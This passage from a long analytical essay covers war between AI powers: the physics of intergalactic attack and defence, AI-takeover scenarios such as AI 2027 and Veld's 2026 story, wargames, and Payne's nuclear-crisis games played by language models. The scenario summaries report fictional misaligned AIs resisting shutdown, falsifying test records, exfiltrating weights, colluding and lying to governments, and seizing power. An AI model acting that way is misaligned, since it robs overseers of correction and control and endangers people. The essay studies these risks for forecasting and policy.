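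The beams would also be harder to focus than Millidge expects. The radius of a laser beam at its target is about

1.22 × λ*L*/*D*,

where λ is the wavelength, *L* the distance and *D* the width of the array. With a wavelength of one micrometre, an array 1,000 kilometres wide produces a beam about 29 million kilometres in radius at Andromeda's distance. Shrinking that to 300 kilometres, roughly what Millidge has in mind, takes an array almost 100 million kilometres wide. *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an anonymous physics review, makes the same objection, though it overstates the necessary width at least a thousandfold. But poor focus would not save a planet. Earth would catch about one part in 20 million of the wider beam, enough to destroy it in half a day.

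The main weakness of beams is that they have to be aimed with old information. The attacker sees its target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. The attacker can predict the orbits of stars and planets over that time, but not the path of a habitat with engines. Millidge therefore advises defenders to draw the hydrogen out of their stars and spread it among billions of habitats that change course at random. If a habitat changed its speed by a kilometre per second, five million years later it could be anywhere within a circle about 17 light-years in radius. At full power, the attacker would need about 25 years to melt ten centimetres of steel across that circle, and would destroy only one of the billions of habitats. A change of only a metre per second would not be enough, because the attacker could cover the smaller circle in 13 minutes.

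**Relativistic projectiles.** An object moving close to the speed of light needs no explosive to destroy its target. At 90% of the speed of light, each kilogram carries as much kinetic energy as 28 megatons of TNT would release, according to *The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection* (2026). A projectile can carry sensors and small engines to look for targets as it approaches and follow a habitat that changes course.

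The defender has some warning, because light from the projectile arrives before the projectile does. At 0.9c, a projectile from Andromeda takes about 2.78 million years to arrive, 280,000 years longer than the light from its launch (Millidge gives 250,000). The warning is shorter if the projectile flies faster or if the defender first sees it nearby.

| Distance at first sighting | Warning at 0.9c | Warning at 0.99c | Warning at 0.999c |
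|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million light-years | 280,000 years | 25,000 years | 2,500 years |
| 1,000 light-years | 111 years | 10 years | 1 year |
| 1 light-year | 41 days | 4 days | 9 hours |
| 1 light-hour | 7 minutes | 36 seconds | 4 seconds |

Some readers object that weapons travelling near the speed of light would take the defender by surprise. The table partly supports this objection, since going from 0.9c to 0.999c takes about 16 times as much energy but cuts the warning time by a factor of more than 100. Millidge answers that the defender could place sensors far outside the galaxy and scatter dust along the likely routes, so that projectiles light up when they hit it. With sensors 1,000 light-years out, a defender would have at least a year to respond in every case in the table.

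Stopping a projectile takes much less energy than launching it, because the defender only has to make it miss. A laser can blind its sensors and boil material off one side, which pushes it off course. The anonymous review objects to Millidge that this push would take about 10^20 joules for a projectile of a billion kilograms, but that is only a millionth of the roughly 10^26 joules the projectile carries. The estimate assumes that the defender can push for 4,000 seconds, the time the projectile takes to cover its last light-hour. A defender that first saw it at that distance would have only 400 seconds, because the light would take an hour to arrive, so this is another reason to place sensors farther out.

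**Invasion fleets.** Invading ships have to slow down before they arrive, and if they brake with rockets, they have to carry the fuel. If a ship's exhaust leaves at a tenth of the speed of light, stopping from 0.9c takes about 2.5 million tonnes of ship and fuel for every tonne that arrives. Stopping from 0.1c takes less than three tonnes, but the journey then lasts 25 million years. The engines also point towards the defender during braking. Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) quotes Millidge's estimate that a large fleet would probably brake for thousands of years and be impossible to miss. Magnetic sails need no braking fuel, but they heat the surrounding gas and make it glow. Millidge expects an invasion only after long bombardment has broken the defenses.

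### Why Millidge expects defense to win

In a war between galaxies, the attacker has to send energy or matter across millions of light-years, while the defender acts close to home with up-to-date information. An attacker in Andromeda would wait five million years to learn whether its first strike had worked. Millidge concludes that the attacker would use more resources on the war than it could gain from the defender's ruined galaxy. Even an AI that wanted only to make as many paperclips as possible would do better to use its own galaxy.

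He makes two exceptions. A young civilization that still keeps its industry around stars could lose almost everything in a first strike, and humanity, on one planet with a predictable orbit, is even more exposed. An attacker might also want to destroy its enemy for ideological reasons, whatever it loses by doing so.

Dispersal has disadvantages even if no attack comes. Minds that think fast need their parts close together, and the richest sources of energy are stars and the black hole at the galaxy's centre, which the defender cannot hide. A beam gives no warning, so a civilization must disperse before it detects a threat. Millidge suggests sheltering some equipment behind the central black hole, but the review points out that a black hole's gravity can focus light behind it.

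The review also objects that Millidge's result depends on assuming equal opponents. This is a strong criticism if one civilization is a billion years older or controls many more galaxies, since it could keep attacking inefficiently until the defender ran out of interceptors. The review still concludes that defense would probably have the advantage. The problems it raises with beams would hurt the attacker more than the defender, who uses lasers at much shorter range.

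Self-replicating probes are the most serious challenge. *The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection* calls them the only weapon that could destroy life across a whole galaxy from outside, because they build their weapons from the target's resources. If each probe makes ten more every 5,000 years, a million probes become 10^17 within 55,000 years. The article concludes that a defense must stop every probe, since a single survivor could restart the process. That probably overstates the danger to a well-watched galaxy, because one surviving probe would have only ten descendants after 5,000 years, and the defender could spend that time searching. A survivor would be much more dangerous in a galaxy whose sensors were already under bombardment.

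The probes may also fail on the way. The article estimates that cosmic rays would flip each bit of an unprotected probe's memory about eight times during a crossing of 25 million years. Error correction could repair this damage as it occurred, but copying also introduces mistakes. If each generation had a 99.9% chance of copying itself perfectly, only 37% of probes would match the original after 1,000 generations. A mutant that stopped attacking and only reproduced would spread faster than the probes that still fought.

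These arguments assume that today's physics is complete. A wormhole, for example, could let an invader bring in reinforcements after landing a single small probe. It might equally let defenders move their forces instantly, so unknown physics makes the conclusion less certain without clearly favouring the attacker.

### Whether distance would keep the peace

In *Why we should think twice about colonizing space*, the philosopher Torres (2018) argues that settling space could make human extinction more likely. According to the extract in Genetic Literacy Project's *Viewpoint* (2018), settlers would create their own cultures, languages and governments. In a longer academic version, Torres expects them to become separate species that fear and fight one another indefinitely, and imagines weapons able to destroy whole galaxies. Philosophical Disquisitions (2018) quotes the paper's conclusion that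 every second of delay in settling space is "immensely desirable".

In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, the astronomer Ćirković (2018) replies that interstellar war would rarely make sense. Defenders would have an advantage of several orders of magnitude in reconnaissance, supply and concentrating their forces. If they were losing, they could destroy whatever the attacker had come to take. A plunderer would do better to go elsewhere, because even if settlers occupied 99% of the galaxy's stars, billions would remain undefended. Someone who wanted to spread an ideology could do it with fewer resources by radio. Like Millidge, Ćirković makes an exception for a very large gap in technology, though he thinks such a gap could arise only between humans and aliens, not between two branches of humanity.

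He also calculates that pulling apart the stars of the Milky Way would take about 6 × 10^50 joules, equivalent to converting the entire mass of more than 3,000 Suns into energy. This is a good reason to doubt that a weapon could destroy the galaxy, but an attacker could kill the inhabitants and leave the stars in place.

He is less convincing when he claims that aggression comes from biological evolution and that advanced beings would outgrow it. He admits that different goals could still cause conflict, and powers without aggressive instincts can also fight because they cannot trust each other's promises. But he is right that people could become just as diverse without leaving Earth, where their enemies would be much easier to reach. Delaying settlement would therefore not remove the danger Torres describes, and if other intelligent species exist, it would also leave the galaxy to them.

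Anders Sandberg, who studies what civilizations could achieve within the laws of physics, takes a position between the two. In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, he concluded that war looks unlikely at some scales but not at others. A missile fired at Mars takes months to arrive, which gives the target time to move, but in orbit around Earth everything is close together, so lasers, missiles and debris are very dangerous.

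The table shows why scale matters so much. It assumes that the target changes speed by one kilometre per second just after giving off the light the attacker uses to aim.

| Distance | Age of the information when a beam arrives | How far the target has strayed |
|---|---|---|
| Across the Solar System (4 light-hours) | 8 hours | 29,000 km |
| To a neighbouring star (4 light-years) | 8 years | 250 million km |
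| To Andromeda (2.5 million light-years) | 5 million years | 17 light-years |

Millidge agrees that attacker and defender are much more evenly matched when they live around neighbouring stars or share a galaxy, though he still gives the defender a small advantage. The wars that matter most to people alive today would be fought at the shortest of these distances, where the argument that the defender has the advantage is weakest.

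Sandberg also recommends backup civilizations, which could resettle a region after its inhabitants destroy themselves or suffer some disaster. Such backups would help a civilization survive a lost war, though an enemy might resettle the empty region first.

### If first claims last

If defense is as strong as Millidge thinks, whoever settles a galaxy first will probably keep it. Wiblin describes the result as a stable patchwork of civilizations, with borders fixed during a "land grab" lasting a few million years. Millidge expects wars mainly where two groups of settlers reach the same galaxy at about the same time. Strong defenses would protect cruel settlers as well as kind ones, so a bad initial division would be very hard to correct.

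That makes the period before launch more dangerous. A war on Earth might destroy a fifth of the world's industry and delay settlement by decades, but it would hardly reduce the number of galaxies the winner could reach. For a power that cares mainly about those galaxies, *d* is close to zero unless the war might leave no one able to launch. The bargaining range is then very narrow, and even a slight disagreement about who would win could prevent a deal.

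On the other hand, billions of galaxies are easy to divide in almost any proportion. Strong defenses would also make the division hold once the settlers had arrived, because neither side could take back what it had conceded. The parties would have to trust each other only until then, and their hardest task would be making sure that neither secretly sent probes to the other's share.

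## Published scenarios of conflict among AI powers

The AI Futures Project and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, have written detailed scenarios in which AI powers come close to war. The powers settle in most of them and fight in one. The scenarios help show which assumptions lead to a settlement and which to war.

### Agent-4 and its allies

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, Steven Veld's 2026 scenario for the AI Futures Project, changes two assumptions in the group's earlier story, *AI 2027*. In the new scenario, the leading American company, OpenBrain, has two close rivals, and its misaligned AI, Agent-4, resists a shutdown. OpenBrain enters 2027 a month ahead of the two rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs. The Chinese company DeepCent is more than six months behind until Chinese hackers steal the weights of an OpenBrain model, which DeepCent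 turns into its own AI, Deep-1.

Because the American race is so close, the companies sell powerful models before they have fixed them. One of these models causes the four hospital deaths, and the public outcry prepares the government to act. A reader objected that people would forget four deaths within days, and guessed that it would take about 10,000 deaths to change policy. If the reader is right, the government would probably respond more slowly to later events in the scenario.

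Having three companies also means more kinds of AI. OpenBrain and NeuroMorph let their models reason in an internal code that humans can't read. Elaris waits to do this until it has better ways of checking such a model, and its Elara-3 turns out to be mostly aligned. Veld thinks having more companies makes it more likely that at least one succeeds at alignment, though he admits he is more optimistic about this than his colleagues.

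By September, Agent-4 is better than any human at AI research and has long-term goals that conflict with those of its makers. It expects them to find out, so it uses its role in OpenBrain's cybersecurity to let the next Chinese theft succeed. DeepCent asks Deep-1 to study the stolen copy, but Deep-1 is misaligned too, and the two AIs secretly combine hundreds of thousands of copies of themselves throughout the company. Either would betray the other if it could take over alone, but neither can, so they remain allies.

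In October a whistleblower leaks the evidence against Agent-4. The American government has Agent-4 and Elara-3 test each other, but the results are ambiguous because Agent-4 has already altered its records. The President orders Agent-4 shut down anyway, and the government later moves most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris, which has absorbed NeuroMorph. DeepCent also freezes its copies, but by then Agent-4 has sent its weights to cryptocurrency farms and small cloud providers around the world.

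Agent-4 publishes its weights on 5 November and offers to help governments. The rest of the story depends on many states fearing American dominance more than a suspect AI. The United States offers to share 15% of its AI computing power with countries that accept inspections. Russia, Iran, Brazil, India, Pakistan and others refuse, because they would still depend on American goodwill. Agent-4 also helps criminals, which gives governments another reason to want its help with policing. Veld assumes inspectors could recognise Agent-4 by a digital "fingerprint", but he considers this highly uncertain.

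### Why the war stops after one exchange

By late November, Agent-4 and Deep-2, the improved version of Deep-1, control weapons in many countries and are helping terrorists make viruses. They still put their chance of taking over at 10%, and much of that chance depends on turning humans against each other. Neither has broken into any country's nuclear command system. Like any declining power, they have a reason to act now, because the United States has far more computing power and Elara-3 will soon overtake them both.

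On 4 December an Iranian drone swarm hits an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates. Russia and China warn that further American progress in AI could justify a nuclear response. The United States destroys much of Iran's drone infrastructure and then stops, because Elara-3 has advised American leaders to seek a deal. Agent-4 and Deep-2 conclude that they probably can't provoke a war large enough to cripple society's defences.

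Deep-2 and Agent-4 contact Elara-3 directly and offer to leave Earth alone in return for most of the rest of the universe. The three AIs agree that Deep-2 will get 50% of space, Agent-4 25%, and Elara-3 25% on behalf of the United States and its allies. Deep-2 gets twice as much as Agent-4 because it has more computing power and the trust of China's government, which is much stronger than any of Agent-4's hosts.

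Agent-4 and Deep-2 therefore get three quarters of space although they would probably lose a war. According to Veld, Elara-3 minds the deaths a war would cause and, like the humans it represents, prefers a small certain share to the risk of losing everything. Moderate caution alone would not explain this division. Suppose that the 10% is also Agent-4 and Deep-2's chance of winning a war, so Elara-3's is 90%, and that Elara-3 values a share *x* of space at √*x*. If it ignored the destruction, it would value a war the same as a guaranteed 81% of space (0.9² = 0.81). To accept 25%, which is worth √0.25 = 0.5, it would have to count the deaths as a loss of at least 0.4 on a scale where owning all of space is worth 1. The deal makes more sense if Elara-3 cares mainly about Earth, which it keeps.

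### How Consensus-1 keeps the deal

The bargain needs an enforcer, because Elara-3 could soon become strong enough to ignore it, and its rivals might develop decisive weapons. The three AIs design a new AI, Consensus-1, to enforce both a public treaty on AI arms control and the secret division of space. The White House knows about both, but Agent-4 and Deep-2 tell their host governments only about the treaty.

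Consensus-1 must run on most of the world's AI chips, and making chips that can run nothing else will take almost a year. For the first few months, the treaty's members shut down about 90% of AI computing power and cut the fast connections between the remaining chips so nobody can train a new model. Inspectors can check both measures by sight. Intelligence agencies must also find hidden data centres and stop Agent-4 from adding to its biological weapons. The economy suffers badly, but the deal survives. Tamper-resistant devices then let auditors confirm that servers are not training AI, so the members restore the fast connections and gradually reopen their data centres. By the end of 2028 Consensus-1 is running on most AI chips, and a speed limit then replaces the ban on AI progress.

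In the following decades, Consensus-1 divides space as agreed. Elara-3 helps overthrow China's government and other authoritarian regimes, whose leaders learn too late that their AI advisers have betrayed them. Humanity settles other galaxies under an American-led world government but can never have the other three quarters of space.

Veld writes that if the deal fell through, Agent-4 and Deep-2 would try to take over and a world war would follow. He found it hard to judge which outcome was more likely, and chose the peaceful one largely because it was easier to work out.

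Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped shape the story, said it felt "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic". He thought the United States might have kept racing and won everything, or a third world war might have broken out. He still takes the story seriously, because sudden upheaval followed by a grand treaty is quite common in the role-play exercises his group runs.

### The two endings of *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo and his colleagues published *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, OpenBrain is far ahead of its American rivals and about two months ahead of its Chinese rival, DeepCent. The takeoff lasts nine months, from an AI that can replace the best human programmers in March 2027 to superintelligence in December. The American government asks the Pentagon for a plan to attack Chinese data centres, while Chinese hawks want to move against Taiwan, which makes more than 80% of American AI chips. American officials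 also worry that a rogue AI might seek protection from a foreign enemy, but nobody knows how to prevent this. Veld's scenario is largely about a rogue AI doing so.

In the scenario AI 2027, a committee of company managers and government officials has to decide in October 2027 whether to keep using an AI called Agent-4 after researchers find signs that it is misaligned. In the scenario's "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. China's leader fears both American superintelligence and his own AI, and offers large concessions for a pause. The US President refuses because America is winning.

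Agent-4 builds a successor, Agent-5, that serves Agent-4's interests. In 2028 the American and Chinese AIs agree to support each other against humans, while each tells its own government that the other side is preparing terrifying weapons. Both countries give their AIs control of a huge military build-up. In 2029 the AIs propose that a jointly designed successor called Consensus-1 replace them both and serve all of humanity. The governments accept, but Consensus-1 serves the two misaligned AIs, which preferred a compromise to a fight. In mid-2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors. The deal prevents a war between the AIs but also removes the rivalry that might have stopped either of them.

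In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to reassess. OpenBrain cuts Agent-4's copies off from each other, catches them in contradictory lies and shuts Agent-4 down. Kokotajlo later called it a flaw that Agent-4 gives up so easily. Its safer replacement at first speeds up research only 20-fold, compared with Agent-4's 70-fold, so DeepCent catches up. The American government then gives OpenBrain the computing power of its domestic rivals, leaving OpenBrain with five times as much as DeepCent. China begins to consider war if it can't get a mutual slowdown.

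In December 2027, diplomats discuss a pause, a joint research project and an international regulator, but the two countries agree on nothing. Neither wants to appear to give in, and neither trusts the available inspection methods. Two months later, the President decides to try to outbuild China. He hopes that China won't go to war, and that if it does, the two sides can make a deal before anyone uses nuclear weapons. They would then have to make a deal he has just declined, while trusting each other even less.

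The slowdown ending leaves power over the future with the American committee. Rodriguez and Cox describe the two endings as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power. They add that Kokotajlo's team has since published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which sets out what the team thinks should happen. In it, the United States and China make a verified deal that delays superintelligence until 2040. *AI 2027*, by contrast, was an attempt at prediction.

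### Hot War and other rivalries

In *Advanced AI*, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) wrote five scenarios for the Centre for Future Generations, each with two endings. They consulted experts and varied how fast AI improves and how many organisations control it. One scenario, Arms Race, has an ending in which AI powers fight.

In Arms Race, the United States and China both believe that AI will determine which is stronger, and neither can verify what the other is doing. China steals American models in 2027 but can't run them efficiently on its own chips. In February 2028 an American cyberattack sets China's main project back by a month. China's president fears that the United States will have superhuman AI before 2029 and could then destroy China's nuclear weapons before China could launch them. In July he proposes a pause on military AI and links it to Taiwan. The United States refuses because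 it could not check whether China complied.

In the ending called Hot War, Chinese troops land on Taiwan a month later. Both sides have automated most of their command systems, so they begin retaliating within seconds and with little human oversight. Drones sink aircraft carriers within hours, and explosions destroy Taiwan's main chip factories. As China starts to lose, it strikes data centres in the United States that American forces rely on. The scenario ends with the United States hitting Chinese data centres in return and warning that it will treat another such attack as a nuclear first strike.

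In the other ending, Multipolar World, China blockades Taiwan instead of invading and threatens to use nuclear weapons. The United States backs down and both countries pause some military AI programmes. Outside auditors watch the main data centres and chip factories, but each government suspects the other of having hidden sites. The European Union, which helps with the monitoring, gains enough influence to become a third power. Lasting peace depends on avoiding war for another two years, until chips that record and restrict AI training can replace the existing ones.

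Both endings start from the same technology, fears and failed proposal. They diverge depending on whether China lands troops or sends ships. This fits the earlier argument that a rapid shift in power creates a motive for war, but the motive alone doesn't determine whether a government will act on it.

Two more endings bear on war between AI powers. In Unstable Pause, an AI called Nova escapes and makes about $140,000, mainly from scams and theft. More than a year later, an American company warns that it can no longer make its newest model safe enough to release. The United States and China then agree to stop their companies from releasing more capable models, but both countries may keep developing them internally. In 2031 the United States allows a limited fleet of AI researchers to work on approved projects, and China does the same within days. Generals on both sides treat the programmes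 as a race.

In Loss of Control, most advanced AI systems are misaligned in different ways. They negotiate secretly for months, avoiding war with each other because they fear mutual destruction, and then kill or blackmail political and business leaders in 2032. They build a successor that pursues a weighted mix of their goals, the kind of merger that Harsanyi's theorem describes. A few of them care about humans, so the successor sets aside safe zones with a combined area the size of North America. People live there in comfort but may not leave, and by 2196 only 220 million remain.

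### How the scenarios compare

| Scenario | Takeoff | Powers | Who controls the AI | Trigger | Outcome | Fate of humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veld's 2026 scenario | fast, within a year | three AI systems and their host states | two AIs act for themselves, and one serves the United States | drone strike on a data centre | brief exchange, then a bargain | survive with Earth and a quarter of space |
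| Race ending | fast, nine months | two | the AIs, though governments think they do | military build-up | AIs merge without a war | nearly all killed in 2030 |
| Slowdown ending | fast, about a year | two | an American committee, with Chinese control in doubt | China's fear of falling behind | United States tries to outbuild China | a small group holds power |
| Hot War | superhuman AI expected within months | two | governments, with automated command | Chinese landing on Taiwan | war, close to nuclear use | left open |
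| Multipolar World | superhuman AI expected within months | two, later three | governments | Chinese blockade of Taiwan | uneasy truce | live under constant threat of war |
| Unstable Pause | slow, several years | two | governments and companies, imperfectly | fear of falling behind | pause weakens without a war | left open |
| Loss of Control | one to two years | many AI systems | the AIs | AIs seize power | AIs merge without a war | confined and dwindling |

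In these stories, AI systems that act for themselves always make a deal, while the full-scale war is between two governments. This pattern is weak evidence. Veld borrowed Consensus-1 from *AI 2027*, so the two stories don't support each other independently. He also tried an ending without Consensus-1 and one in which it protected the interests of many nations, but ran into problems with both. He couldn't tell whether the problems reflected something about the world or his own lack of imagination.

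The stories may also make peace look more likely than it is, because wars are hard to write. Veld left out the world war partly for that reason, and Hot War ends just before readers would learn how many people die.

A more useful pattern is that agreements depend on verification. In Arms Race, the United States refuses a pause because it can't check compliance. The December talks in the slowdown ending fail partly for the same reason. In Veld's scenario, a treaty becomes possible when the parties accept crude measures that inspectors can see, at great economic cost. He concluded that such a treaty would work only if people had already invested in the inspection technology, and writing the story made him think this work was more important.

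### What a scenario can show

Writing a scenario can show that a chain of events is consistent, and it can also expose a gap in an earlier argument. Until he read Veld's story, Kokotajlo hadn't thought carefully about what two misaligned AIs might do if one country stole the other's model. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* similarly presents its scenarios as plausible paths that governments can use to test their policies.

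A scenario can't show how likely a war is. If a story has ten steps and each is 80% likely once the previous ones have happened, the whole story has about an 11% chance of coming true. Adding detail makes a story more vivid but less likely. But many other stories could end in the same war, so the low probability of any one story doesn't show that war is unlikely.

Parts of a scenario can still be checked against events. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, published by the AI Futures Project in February 2026, Eli Lifland and Kokotajlo compared their story with the first months it covered. They found that AI was progressing at about 58–66% of the predicted pace, averaged by category. Averaging over individual predictions gave 75%, with a median of 84%, but they considered that a worse measure. Progress on SWE-bench Verified, a test of how well AI fixes software bugs, was surprisingly slow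 compared with the 85% score they had predicted for mid-2025.

At 65% of the original pace, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected slower growth in computing power and in the number of human researchers, which moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. A takeoff of about two years would give rival powers much more time to negotiate than the nine months in the story. But Kokotajlo's median estimate of its length was about one year, and Lifland's was about two. The predictions they graded were about 2025, before any military build-up or treaty in the story, so the results are evidence about the speed of AI progress but not about whether AI powers would fight.

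## Tabletop exercises and simulated crises

In a tabletop exercise, different people usually play the different sides, whereas in a written scenario the writer decides what every side does. A sensible plan can therefore fail in an exercise because a rival does something unexpected. A facilitator sets the scene and decides what follows from each move. Researchers have also put AI models in charge of imaginary nuclear powers. These exercises show how people or models behave under particular rules, which may differ greatly from the conditions AI powers would face.

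### Races and attacks in Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about a race to build "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. The four teams usually play the United States, China and two technology companies. In each turn, which covers two years, a team chooses two policy actions and divides up its research effort without knowing what the others have chosen. It can keep either choice secret. The facilitator decides the results, often with dice, using scores for each team's budget and soft, military and cyber power.

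*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what three facilitators saw in 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. When the companies published all their research, they almost always raced each other. In most games, governments joined the race indirectly by backing their own companies. In a large minority of games, the two states competed directly, usually after taking over companies or forming partnerships with them.

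In quite a few games, the trailing bloc attacked to stop the leader from finishing its AI technology. Most weapons in the game are cyber or conventional, but players used nuclear weapons in a few games. The facilitators think the trailing bloc feels justified in attacking if no treaty would protect its independence once the leader has the technology. This is another example of the commitment problem, and it made the facilitators much more worried about direct military conflict over AI.

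Gruetzemacher and colleagues observed that building up armed forces could be less destabilising than building up cyber power, perhaps because teams could acquire cyber power unnoticed. One bloc often led in AI research while the other led in hacking. A successful theft could then erase the lead in AI research on the last turn, when nobody had time to negotiate. In about a third of the most recent games, China used force to seize Taiwan's chip factories. Losing the factories slowed AI progress but did not stop it.

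Good outcomes almost always required rivals to cooperate. They were most likely when players recognised the danger early, built trust over several turns and signed agreements with strong verification. Pausing before anyone reached human-level AI also helped, as did guarantees that both democratic and non-democratic governments would keep their independence. But only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop AI jointly, and usually at least one party cheated. No team delayed the release of a finished system over safety concerns, although the facilitators offered that choice in almost every game and many players knew the risks well.

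### How much of this the rules produced

Some of these results follow from the design of the game. Its creators made AI progress faster than they expected in reality, and had companies race ahead unless governments acted early. When there was a treaty, the facilitator could secretly ask each party whether it wanted to cheat, which may have given players the idea. Cheating was harder if the parties had put more effort into verification.

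The scoring also makes a world of several AI powers look dangerous. Often more than one team finished its AI on the last turn. Each of these teams then rolled dice to see whether its system was safe, and a single unsafe system ruled out a good ending. If each system had an 80% chance of being safe, the chance of a good ending would be 80% with one system and only 51% with three. The rule doesn't let a safe system stop an unsafe one, so the game cannot test whether having several systems makes the world safer.

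The study's reliance on the facilitators' memories adds further uncertainty, because they filled in a standard form after only 17 of the 43 games. Using those forms as a reminder, each facilitator listed answers to three broad questions, and a colleague who had run none of the games helped group the answers. The three facilitators also designed the game and co-wrote the study. They mostly describe results with phrases such as "quite a few games", which cannot be turned into reliable frequencies.

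The players were also unusual. At least 39 games included people working in or training for AI development or governance, and 21 took place in the United Kingdom. The facilitators noticed that players, who came mainly from Europe and the United States, were less comfortable playing Chinese leaders than Western ones. Players portrayed China as at least as careful about AI safety as the United States, but this is better evidence of what they believed about China than of what China would do.

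Judging by Kokotajlo's remark, treaties may be more common in the AI Futures Project's role-play exercises than in Intelligence Rising, but the remark is an impression rather than a count. The difference could come from the rules, the players or which games the organisers remember best, so neither series gives a usable estimate of how often AI powers would make a deal.

### Whom to blame for an attack

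RAND's Day After AGI exercises are shorter and deal with one crisis at a time. In a typical run, 10 to 16 people spend two hours playing senior American officials who must advise the president. Girven, writing about the project, counts 52 runs of nine scenarios over about a year, or more than 1,400 player hours.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. It begins when a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, drones, and water and power systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks hit other countries, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the story, the players learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents are now spreading through networks worldwide and taking over factories, and they don't communicate with anyone.

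The players' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to block further Chinese moves, for example near Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted an international coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they needed China's help immediately to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for that help, so a wrong guess might start a war with the country whose help it needed most.

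Waiting for better evidence was also risky. The players leaned towards more aggressive responses when they were unsure whether another attack was coming. An AI system trying to make humans fight each other, like Agent-4 in Veld's scenario, could exploit this by disguising an attack as Chinese and threatening further attacks. The players identified some measures that would help regardless of who was responsible, such as protecting military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised and preparing to disable dangerous robots.

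Robot Insurgency is better at revealing gaps in preparation than at predicting a war. Nobody played China or the AI, so the players never found out how either would respond to their decisions. After a week, the players also learned who was responsible, whereas a real government might never be sure. Current or former officials filled 17 of the 50 places in the four runs, and 11 of those 17 were in a single run. Most of the other players were policy analysts, who may tolerate uncertainty better than a president whose citizens have just died.

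### The belief that being first is decisive

A companion report, *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), covers six runs of another scenario, Two Moonshots. The players first learn that China plans to spend $200 billion to achieve AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announces that it has crossed a threshold it regards as AGI and asks the government for support.

The players received the same intelligence but disagreed about how much being first would matter. Those who expected it to bring a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. They also gave more serious thought to measures that might help American AI but make relations with China less stable. Players who worried more about unsafe AI were willing to give up some of America's lead in return for an understanding with China.

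RAND's formal race models assign a value to being first, but here the players had to judge it. Their disagreement supports Burdette and Demelash's view that the danger of a preventive attack depends heavily on what leaders believe about AGI. It also suggests that better intelligence about a rival's project might not resolve such disagreements. Two advisers could agree on how close China was to AGI and still recommend opposite policies, because they defined AGI differently or disagreed about how long its advantages would last.

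In *Two Moonshots* and *Robot Insurgency*, the designers decided in advance what China would do. *Red Kraken* describes an exercise in which the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, used an AI agent to play the Chinese government. Members of Congress from both parties played the US government during a crisis over Taiwan in 2027. The agent was trained on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. It could react to the players' moves, but its training covered only what China had done or written in the past. A government that feared losing its independence to a superintelligence might behave very differently.

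### Three AI models in a nuclear crisis

Payne (2026) used no human players in *AI Arms and Influence*. Three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, led imaginary nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One state had more nuclear weapons and the other had more troops. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, making 21 games and 329 turns.

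Each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Both sides acted at the same time. Any action at the level of nuclear signalling or above had a 5–15% chance of accidentally becoming more severe, and only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended.

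Payne reports "tactical nuclear use" in 20 of the 21 games (95%), meaning that at least one side took an action ranked at or above a limited nuclear strike on a military target. These actions include two that are only threats, one to destroy major cities and one to launch a final strike, so a game could count without anyone firing a nuclear weapon. The figure is a share of games, not turns, and does not measure how many games ended in nuclear war. Payne also reports that both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, such as announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons, in 95% of games.

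All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because accidents escalated the already extreme actions it had chosen, which were a final warning in one case and several tactical nuclear strikes in the other.

### What deadlines changed

Nine of the games had no deadline apart from a 40-turn limit. In the other 12, the models were told that the game would end after 12 to 20 turns and that whoever held more territory would win. The table gives each model's results against the other two, and the nuclear columns also include its game against itself.

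| Model | Wins and losses without a deadline | Wins and losses with a deadline | Games in which it reached the tactical nuclear level | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 86% | never |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 64% | twice, by accident |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 79% | once, by choice |

GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most when games had a deadline. Without one, it was so restrained that its opponents learned they could escalate safely, and it lost every game. With a deadline, it reached the tactical nuclear level in every game. In one, it acted cautiously for 18 turns, then chose a nuclear campaign on turn 19. Gemini had observed that GPT-5.2 often did less than it announced, and predicted a conventional attack.

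The models often predicted each other's moves well, but a rival's past behaviour was a poor guide once the deadline was near. This is a reason for caution about relying on AI forecasts to keep the peace. An AI takeoff could create a similar deadline for a trailing power that expected to lose its ability to resist within months. A model that seemed safe in long, slow simulations might therefore behave very differently in such a crisis.

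The evidence for the deadline effect is suggestive but thin. GPT-5.2 won six of its 12 games against other models, and all six had deadlines. If deadlines made no difference, its wins would fall that way by chance only about 3% of the time. But with three models to examine, a pattern this strong was more likely to appear by chance in at least one of them. The games with deadlines also used different stories, as Payne acknowledges, so the stories may have caused part of the change.

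### How the game rewarded escalation

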